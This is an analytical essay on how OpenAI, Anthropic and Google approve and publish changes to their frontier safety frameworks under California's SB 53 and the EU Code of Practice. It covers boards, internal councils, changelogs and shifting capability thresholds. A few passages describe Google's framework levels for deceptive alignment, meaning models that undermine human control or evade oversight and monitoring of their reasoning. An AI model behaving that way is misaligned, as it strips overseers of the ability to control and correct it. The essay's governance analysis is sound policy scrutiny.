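More people can propose framework changes at OpenAI than at Anthropic, where only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP. A security officer at OpenAI who thinks a rule has become too weak, for example, can formally ask for a stricter one. Directors are not on OpenAI's list of proposers unless they are also executives. OpenAI drew up the list before it reorganized its preparedness work in July, so the titles may be out of date.

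OpenAI's legal department, working with other staff, oversees the process and decides which updates the framework needs to stay adequate and current. It also chooses the factors for the yearly assessment, such as new regulations, incidents elsewhere in the industry or changes in what models can do. This makes sense for a document meant to satisfy regulators. But lawyers are trained to ask whether a text meets the company's obligations, and a change could meet them and still fail to prevent an accident, which a safety researcher might ask about.

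"Material updates" to the framework go to the Safety and Security Committee, the committee of OpenAI Foundation directors that can hold back a release, and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited. This subsidiary provides OpenAI's models in the EU and is responsible for following the Code. Both bodies receive the updates "for oversight", not for approval, so a change stands unless they persuade or order the company to reverse it.

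OpenAI describes the role of its Irish board as "systemic risk oversight". OpenAI probably took the phrase from the Code, which uses it for the job a company must assign to a board committee or similar body. If so, the lawyers may have been matching the regulator's vocabulary, without intending to deny the directors a vote. The framework's "Update and approval process" section does not name anyone who approves an update.

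That omission is surprising because the Code calls for a description of how the company will confirm updates. The fuller framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office may include that description. The approver is most likely the chief executive or a designee, who makes the equivalent decision under the Preparedness Framework. The committee may also have a vote under its unpublished contract with the company, if that contract covers policies as well as releases.

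OpenAI doesn't say whether the two boards see an update before or after it takes effect. The only deadline in section 7 is for publication, within 30 days of the update. Tier 3, the highest level of cyber risk, now includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many" well-defended critical systems without human help. Under section 7, staff could, for example, change "many" to "most" with effect from 8 March, and a week later OpenAI could release a model that only the old wording would have placed in Tier 3. The committee could then discuss the update on 25 March, and the changelog could appear on 7 April.

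The committee would have had one earlier chance to notice, because OpenAI briefs it on the safety evaluations of major models before release. But staff could accurately describe this model as below Tier 3, and a director would see why that mattered only if they knew the definition had just changed.

### Who decides what is material

The example assumes that OpenAI treats the change as material. The document does not define "material" or name who decides whether a change qualifies. The legal department runs the process, so its lawyers most likely decide. If they consider an update minor, it does not have to go to either board, and OpenAI does not promise to publish a justification for it.

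Changing "many" to "most" could look like a clarification to someone who had not worked on cyber evaluations. Anthropic's insider footnote of May 2025 shows that a small edit can have large effects, but that edit needed the board's approval because the RSP's rule covers every change. Under section 7 of OpenAI's document, directors would have seen a similar edit only if someone in the company had first recognized that it was important.

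The Code requires a changelog entry for every update, however small, and gives the AI Office access to the new text within five business days. If OpenAI follows the Code in full, European officials would therefore see even an edit that never reached the board committee. The committee can already require reports from the company, so it could close this gap by asking for the same documents on the same day.

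OpenAI appears to have announced no update to the Frontier Governance Framework by early December 2026, but it may need one soon. Under the Code, a company's risk levels must include at least one that its model has not reached. OpenAI has three levels for cyber risk and defines Tier 3 in nearly the same words as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in September. If Astra also counts as Tier 3 and is on sale in the EU, OpenAI needs to add a fourth level and describe the protections for it.

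That would clearly be a material change, so the committee and the Irish board should see it. OpenAI has also promised to complete its first yearly assessment for California within 12 months of the law's effective date, by 1 January 2027. The changelog for the next version could show whether the directors saw the text before it took effect, but OpenAI has only promised to record the changes and the reasons for them, not when it presented them to anyone.

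### Anthropic's compliance framework and the board rule

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 and was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In the announcement, Anthropic described the RSP as its "voluntary safety policy" and the new document as its framework for SB 53 and other regulations.

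The RSP does not require Anthropic to get the board's approval or consult the Trust before changing this document. The relevant clause covers "changes to the RSP", and Anthropic says in the same policy that it will address regulatory requirements through separate documents. In a footnote, it adds that it uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense and leaves California's numerical definition to its compliance frameworks.

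SB 53 requires every framework to describe how the company updates it, so the compliance framework must contain its own update procedure. That procedure could include a board vote, but Anthropic does not describe it in the announcement or name the people who may make changes.

Anthropic may already have made a material modification. In December 2025 it listed the risks its framework covered as chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. A page last updated in July 2026 also lists harmful manipulation (Anthropic, 2026). The December list may have been incomplete, or the company may have expanded the framework to match the EU Code. Adding a category of risk would almost certainly be a material modification under California law, and Anthropic would have had 30 days to publish the new text with its reasons. The July page does not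 mention a change or an approval.

This division protects each document differently. Anthropic's board must vote on changes to the RSP, but the company calls that policy voluntary. California can penalize Anthropic for breaking the compliance framework, but the board has no known right to vote on changes to it. OpenAI divides its policies similarly, but its executives can amend either document without a board vote.

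Whether the law covers a document may not depend only on what the company calls it. The legislature defined a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the RSP and the Preparedness Framework fairly well. California's attorney general could argue that each is part of the framework its company must follow. OpenAI has made this argument easier by writing that its two documents "together describe" its practices, and by referring readers of the newer one to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs releases.

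The companies can reasonably answer that the law requires them to publish a framework that meets its conditions, and that each has identified one. If every stricter voluntary promise became enforceable, they would have a reason to stop making such promises. Nobody appears to have tested this argument in court. In the February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, critics alleged that OpenAI had broken both its Preparedness Framework and Californian law. OpenAI had not yet published its separate compliance document. Now that it has, it could reply that the Preparedness Framework is not the one the law refers to.

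Even then, SB 53 would still apply in part to the voluntary documents, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If Anthropic announced that its board had approved an RSP amendment when the board had not, the attorney general could seek a penalty for the false statement.

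### Publication as a substitute for approval

Anthropic argued in its December announcement that SB 53 ensures safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as models improve or competition grows. Two months later, it openly gave up its commitment to pause and published a long explanation. SB 53 can require a company to explain why it weakened a commitment, but it does not prevent the company from weakening it.

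Requiring companies to publish their reasons for a change is still useful. Drafters who know that competitors, journalists and former employees will read those reasons may drop a change they cannot defend. Publication also lets people whom the company did not choose scrutinize the change. For example, after Anthropic's board had approved the February rewrite, readers prompted the company to clarify its definition of faster AI progress.

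A legal duty to justify changes may also make announcements more complete. In 2025, OpenAI didn't list the end of its commitment to test fine-tuned models among its main changes, and Anthropic's changelog for version 2.0 of the RSP omitted the wider exception for competitors. A company that left out a material change to its legal framework today would risk a penalty for failing to publish the required justification. However, the duty probably wouldn't have applied to either omission if the law covers only documents the companies have designated.

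The main weakness of a public justification is that the company may have been training or releasing models under the new rule for up to 30 days before anyone outside reads it. Public criticism can embarrass the company into reversing the change but can't delay it. A director with a vote can withhold approval until staff produce better evidence, and can see confidential test results that a public justification would omit.

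The laws also set no standard for justifying a change. A company could write that the old threshold was "no longer practical" without giving any data. California's maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the law's $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The penalty applies to failures to publish or comply, so a company that openly weakens its framework and then follows the weaker text owes nothing. The EU's much larger fines are a stronger incentive, and the AI Office sees the unredacted text. The office would need enough experts to compare versions closely. When the Code came out, its drafters urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

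Approval and publication also fail in different circumstances. A board that trusts management may pass a bad amendment without comment, but outsiders can still criticize it once they see it. An informed director could do more than outsiders when the reasons for a change depend on secret information, such as how a company's defenses against theft work, because outsiders are much less useful there. A company could combine approval and publication by requiring a board vote in its compliance framework and recording the date of each vote in the changelog. California law would then require the vote, and an employee who knew it had not happened could report the violation anonymously.

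## Google's Frontier Safety Framework and its internal councils

Google has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, and none gives a named body the power to approve changes to the text. The February 2025 version named three internal councils, but their stated job was to approve plans for dealing with dangerous models. Since September 2025, Google has promised that its "appropriate corporate governance bodies" will review each new version. It has not identified these bodies or said whether they can reject a change.

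### Who does what in each version

Google could have a council approve its response to a dangerous model, review how staff apply the framework, or approve changes to the framework's text.

| | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the plan for a model nearing a dangerous level | No body given | "Appropriate" bodies, with three councils as examples | No body given | No body given |
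| Approves the release of a model at that level | No body given | An unnamed governance body | An unnamed "governance function" | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Reviews how Google applies the framework | No body given | The AGI Safety Council | Unnamed governance bodies | Unnamed governance bodies |
| Reviews changes to the text | No body given | No body given | Unnamed governance bodies | Unnamed governance bodies |
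| Approves changes to the text | No body given | No body given | No body given | No body given |

The first version of the framework, which Google DeepMind (2024) called exploratory, had no section on governance. The company expected to review the framework "periodically" and publish substantive revisions "as appropriate".

The councils appeared in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Before each level, it sets an "alert threshold" to warn that a model may cross the level before the next round of tests. Under version 2.0, a model that reached an alert threshold needed a response plan, which the appropriate governance bodies had to review and approve.

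If tests showed that a Gemini model might soon help a poorly funded group cause a mass-casualty attack, staff could propose new filters and tighter security, and a council could reject the plan as too weak. If staff instead proposed redefining the capability level so that the model fell short of it, the framework did not specify a council vote on the change.

Google was vague even about who approves response plans. It gave the three councils as examples, joined by "and/or", so one council's approval could be enough, or a different body could act instead. It did not explain what would happen if two councils disagreed.

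Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) removed the councils' names and no longer required anyone to approve response plans, but it widened the review of releases. Version 2.0 had required a governance body to accept a model's safety case before a general release, but not before a limited one. Version 3.0 extended this requirement to all external releases and, for models that could speed up AI research, to large-scale use inside Google.

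Version 3.0 was also the first to include a rule about changes to the framework. Google would assess at least once a year whether the framework was still suitable and whether the company had followed it. The unnamed bodies would review both the assessment and the updated text. In the previous version, Google used the phrase "reviewed and approved" for response plans that needed a council's consent. For framework updates it wrote only "reviewed", so the bodies may be able to comment on a new version but not block it.

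Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) added a governance section of only three sentences. In it, Google describes its internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive", with clear responsibilities and with legal, compliance and safety reviews that can escalate a problem. A GovAI staff member objected in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the section leaves out who makes which decisions, who can block a release and what happens when teams disagree.

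### The people on the councils

Two of the three councils belong to Google DeepMind, and the third, the Trust & Compliance Council, belongs to Google as a whole. In April 2025 Google DeepMind said Shane Legg, its co-founder and chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council. This council studies the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and recommends safety measures. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior director of responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research and projects against Google's AI Principles. Google appears to have published no member list for the Trust & Compliance Council, and no voting rules for any of the three.

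These leaders also helped to write the framework. Google DeepMind's credits for version 2.0 list King and Demis Hassabis, then the laboratory's chief executive, among the people who led the work, and Legg and Ibrahim among the contributors. Another leader was Tom Lue, whom Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) identified as Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance. If either DeepMind council reviewed version 2.0, its leaders were checking a text they had worked on for an organization they helped to run.

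That overlap might have given the councils plenty of influence, because King could have pressed for a stricter rule during drafting, which is easier than rejecting a finished document. But it would be hard to separate her influence as a council chair from her influence as a senior manager.

There is no public record of a council delaying or altering any version of the framework. Outside input is slightly better documented. Google thanked METR, GovAI, the UK AI Safety Institute and several other organizations for their input on version 2.0, but did not explain what they changed. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) said version 3.0 drew on collaboration with outside experts and lessons from using the earlier versions. They did not mention a council or a vote.

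### How the capability levels changed

An early critique, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, counted seven capability levels in version 1.0, covering autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. Google had defined five grades of security but had not yet decided which grade a model at each capability level would need. In version 2.0, it recommended a grade for each capability level, using RAND's security levels.

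Google has reworded the lower threshold for AI research twice:

- In version 1.0, a model reached it if it *could* significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of improvements in algorithms.
- In version 2.0, it had to be able to accelerate AI progress substantially, or to have done so already. Google's example was twice the rate of 2020 to 2024.
- In versions 3.0 and 3.1, Google must already have used the model to accelerate development, and progress must be "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

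The last change removed the number, the fixed baseline and the word "can". A model that could double the pace of research would now stay below the threshold until someone had used it to do so. Google recommends stronger protection against theft at this level, and that protection would be most useful before the acceleration began. The alert threshold should give some warning, but Google can adjust alert thresholds without amending the framework.

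The wording could soon affect Google's decisions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating parts of the work. In July 2026, Anthropic made its own threshold for AI research harder to reach, an amendment its board had to approve. Google made its comparable change in version 3.0 of its framework, which also introduced the review by unnamed bodies.

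In version 2.0, Google also dropped autonomy as a separate category. It explained in a footnote that a new section on deceptive alignment, meaning AI systems purposefully undermining human control, covered most of the advanced risk. A model would reach the first level in that section if it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that Google could not rule out serious damage to human control. Seven months later, in version 3.0, Google called its levels for this risk "illustrative only" and did not tie them to any decision about whether a model was safe enough.

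Version 3.1 partly reversed this. Google now promises regular risk assessments for such models, and extra safeguards if it finds the risk of using them internally unacceptable. But it also moved the level into a new, lower category called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is "significant but not severe". The level's definition is almost the same as in versions 2.0 and 3.0, which classed it as critical. A model at a tracked level needs a risk assessment but not a full safety case. Version 3.1 also dropped the higher level, for models that could evade monitoring of their written reasoning.

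Other changes widened the framework. Version 3.0 added a level for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings and so cause large-scale harm. Version 3.1 added an earlier threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also raised the recommended security for all misuse levels, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups.

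Flynn and colleagues wrote that version 3.0 "sharpened" the definitions to pick out the most critical threats. The new definitions focus on the harm that matters, but they are harder for an outsider to apply. In version 2.0, a model reached one of the cyber levels if it cut the cost or resources needed for a major attack by at least a factor of ten. In version 3.0, it has to provide enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", which Google does not quantify.

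### What the changelogs leave out

Google explained two changes in footnotes to version 2.0 and logged a broken-link fix in March 2025, but it did not list the main differences from version 1.0. Version 3.0 gives the dates of earlier versions but does not itemize changes. Version 3.1 has the first itemized changelog, with six entries, including ones on the tracked levels, the higher security standard and the governance section.

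The changelog omits at least three changes between versions 3.0 and 3.1. Version 3.0 committed Google to updating the framework at least once a year, whereas version 3.1 commits it only to reviewing the framework. The changelog records that Google merged the misalignment section into another one, but not that a critical level became a tracked one. The third omitted change made the framework stricter. In version 3.0, Google introduced its conditions for accepting the risk of a dangerous model with the words "for example", which left room for other grounds. Google deleted those words in version 3.1.

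The omissions include a change that Google had good reason to advertise, so the list looks more like a quick summary than an attempt to hide weaker commitments. Google also didn't announce version 3.1 separately, but added a short note to its blog post from the previous September.

Google has removed language about pausing deployment or development from its framework, and the changelog starts too late to record the change. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind wrote that if safeguards were not ready in time, it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise testing. In version 2.0, the response plan "may involve" such a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 have no equivalent sentence, though Google still makes adequate security a condition for further development, and a governance function must still accept the remaining risk before a release.

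### Safeguards that depend on other developers

In Version 2.0, Google wrote that some safeguards would do little for society unless the whole industry adopted them. Under a new condition, its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend" on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Read literally, this condition applied to every commitment in the document.

Google deleted that sentence in version 3.0 but allowed comparisons with competitors in individual decisions. When it assesses a release, it can consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker protections, since Google's model would then be less likely to add to the danger. It can also accept less security than it recommends if its protections match those on similar models elsewhere.

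Suppose Google and two competitors each have a model that has sharply accelerated AI research. Google recommends Security Level 3 for such a model, but all three companies protect theirs only at Level 2. Google could judge its security adequate because it matches the others'. If the competitors followed the same rule, they could justify staying at Level 2 by citing Google's security, and no company would have a reason to raise its level first.

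Google also changed its example of when it might lower a recommended security level. In version 2.0, the example was a model no more capable than widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In version 3.0, it was a model similar in capability to others with weaker security. The example no longer relies on any evidence that such models are safe, only on what other companies do.

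Anthropic and OpenAI also allow such comparisons, but Google has not adopted their conditions, which include a vote by Anthropic's board and Trust and a public announcement by OpenAI. A governance function that Google does not name can accept an argument based on such a comparison without telling the public.

### The role of Alphabet's board

Google is a subsidiary of Alphabet, and the framework does not mention Alphabet's board. The "corporate governance bodies" that review new versions could include one of the board's committees, but Google has not confirmed this.

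Alphabet describes its board's role in AI only in general terms. Its *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024) says that reports from a committee and senior managers keep the board "deeply involved" in overseeing AI. In the *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the board's chair, John Hennessy, wrote that directors were actively overseeing the company's approach to responsible AI development. Neither passage mentions the Frontier Safety Framework.

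In October 2025 Alphabet's board created a Risk and Compliance Committee to oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. The Audit Committee kept financial matters and the reliability of Alphabet's infrastructure. A dangerous model would most naturally fall to the new committee, but the proxy statement's summary of the two committees' duties does not mention AI. The same three directors, Roger Ferguson Jr., Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, sit on both committees, according to Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter* and its *Risk and Compliance Committee* page. The reorganization may have had little to do with AI safety. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Is Rethinking Board Risk Oversight* discussed it alongside a settlement agreement, which the outlet took as a sign that investors wanted to temper an aggressive competitive culture.

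Some shareholders have asked the board to make its responsibility for AI explicit. In 2024 Trillium Asset Management, an investment firm, proposed adding AI to the charter of what was then the Audit and Compliance Committee. Trillium argued that this would clarify accountability and pointed out that Microsoft had already given a board committee responsibility for AI. The proposal received 7.40% of the vote, according to PRI, an investor network.

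The pension investors' group SHARE (2026) tried again with Parnassus Investments and PFA Pension. They asked for formal oversight of AI in the Audit Committee's charter and accused the board of having "eliminated clear accountability" for the technology's risks, apparently referring to the October 2025 changes. Those changes removed civil and human rights from the committees' charters, according to the proposal's text in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. The removal matters for privacy and discrimination, but it is weak evidence that the board had given up a role in preventing catastrophic misuse, because the old list of duties did not mention AI either. The investor coalition ICCR (2023) quoted that list, which ran from financial and competition risks to sustainability, in an earlier proposal.

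The board recommended voting against the 2026 proposal, which received 3.73% of the vote in June. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control about half the votes through shares with ten votes each, so the figure understates support among other investors. But even if the founders cast half of all the votes and opposed the proposal, it won less than 8% of the rest. Shareholders are therefore putting little pressure on the board to take formal responsibility for AI, let alone for changes to the framework.

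### One framework for two purposes

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says that Google, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, does not appear to have written a separate document to comply with Californian and European rules, and tentatively welcomes this. Google seems to use the Frontier Safety Framework as both its voluntary policy and its legal one.

Some of the wording supports this. In version 3.0, Google promised to assess whether the framework was suitable for managing "systemic risk", the EU's term. It also promised an earlier review if it had reasonable grounds to doubt the framework's adequacy or its own compliance. That promise closely follows the EU Code of Practice, which Google signed in 2025. Google published the governance section three and a half months after California began to require companies to describe their internal governance.

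Using one document has an advantage for outsiders. If the framework is Google's official one under California's law, the state can penalize the company for breaking any part of it, and Google cannot dismiss a stricter promise as voluntary. The promise to have governance bodies review each new version would also be enforceable, but it would be easy to keep because Google chooses the bodies and has not committed to following their advice.

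California's law may also explain why Google stopped promising to update the framework every year. The law requires only a review, but the old wording exposed Google to a penalty if it left a satisfactory framework unchanged. Avoiding that risk would be a sensible reason for the change, though Google has not said why it made it.

Google may have named an approving body in the full version of its framework, which it gives to the EU's AI Office but does not make public. Google could also argue that one of its councils qualifies as the independent body that the EU Code accepts for overseeing risk management, but a council led by the laboratory's own executives would be a questionable choice.

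### Expertise and independence

One advantage of internal councils is that their members can see confidential test results, question the people who ran the tests and meet at short notice. Legg has spent much of his career thinking about the risks of advanced AI. The three directors on Alphabet's risk committee, who work in investment or as a senior executive at Salesforce, would need considerable help to judge whether a new definition of cyber risk was weaker than the old one. A council that follows a model through development can also object early, when changing course is easier. In his letter, Hennessy similarly describes Alphabet's approach to responsible AI as "fully embedded" in research and product work.

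Google has also held back a product under this system. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public and gave it a restricted release first. But the people who decide on model releases may have no say over the framework's text.

The main objection to these councils is that their members answer to the management whose policy they review. An executive who opposes a looser threshold may be opposing a superior, and cannot raise the disagreement outside the company without risking their career. The Trust & Compliance Council is somewhat further from the researchers because it is part of Google rather than the laboratory, but its members presumably still work for the company. Anthropic's trustees have far less technical expertise than Google's councils, but they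 do not depend on the chief executive for their jobs.

Secrecy makes this problem worse. OpenAI has published the rules for its internal Safety Advisory Group, so outsiders can see how weak it is. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticizes the frameworks of five leading companies, including Google DeepMind, for sometimes lacking "clear decision authority". Google's public explanation of who decides is essentially the three-sentence governance section of its framework. The company could reasonably keep the councils' deliberations private, since they may discuss security weaknesses, but it has less reason not to say which body reviewed version 3.1 and whether that body could have rejected it.
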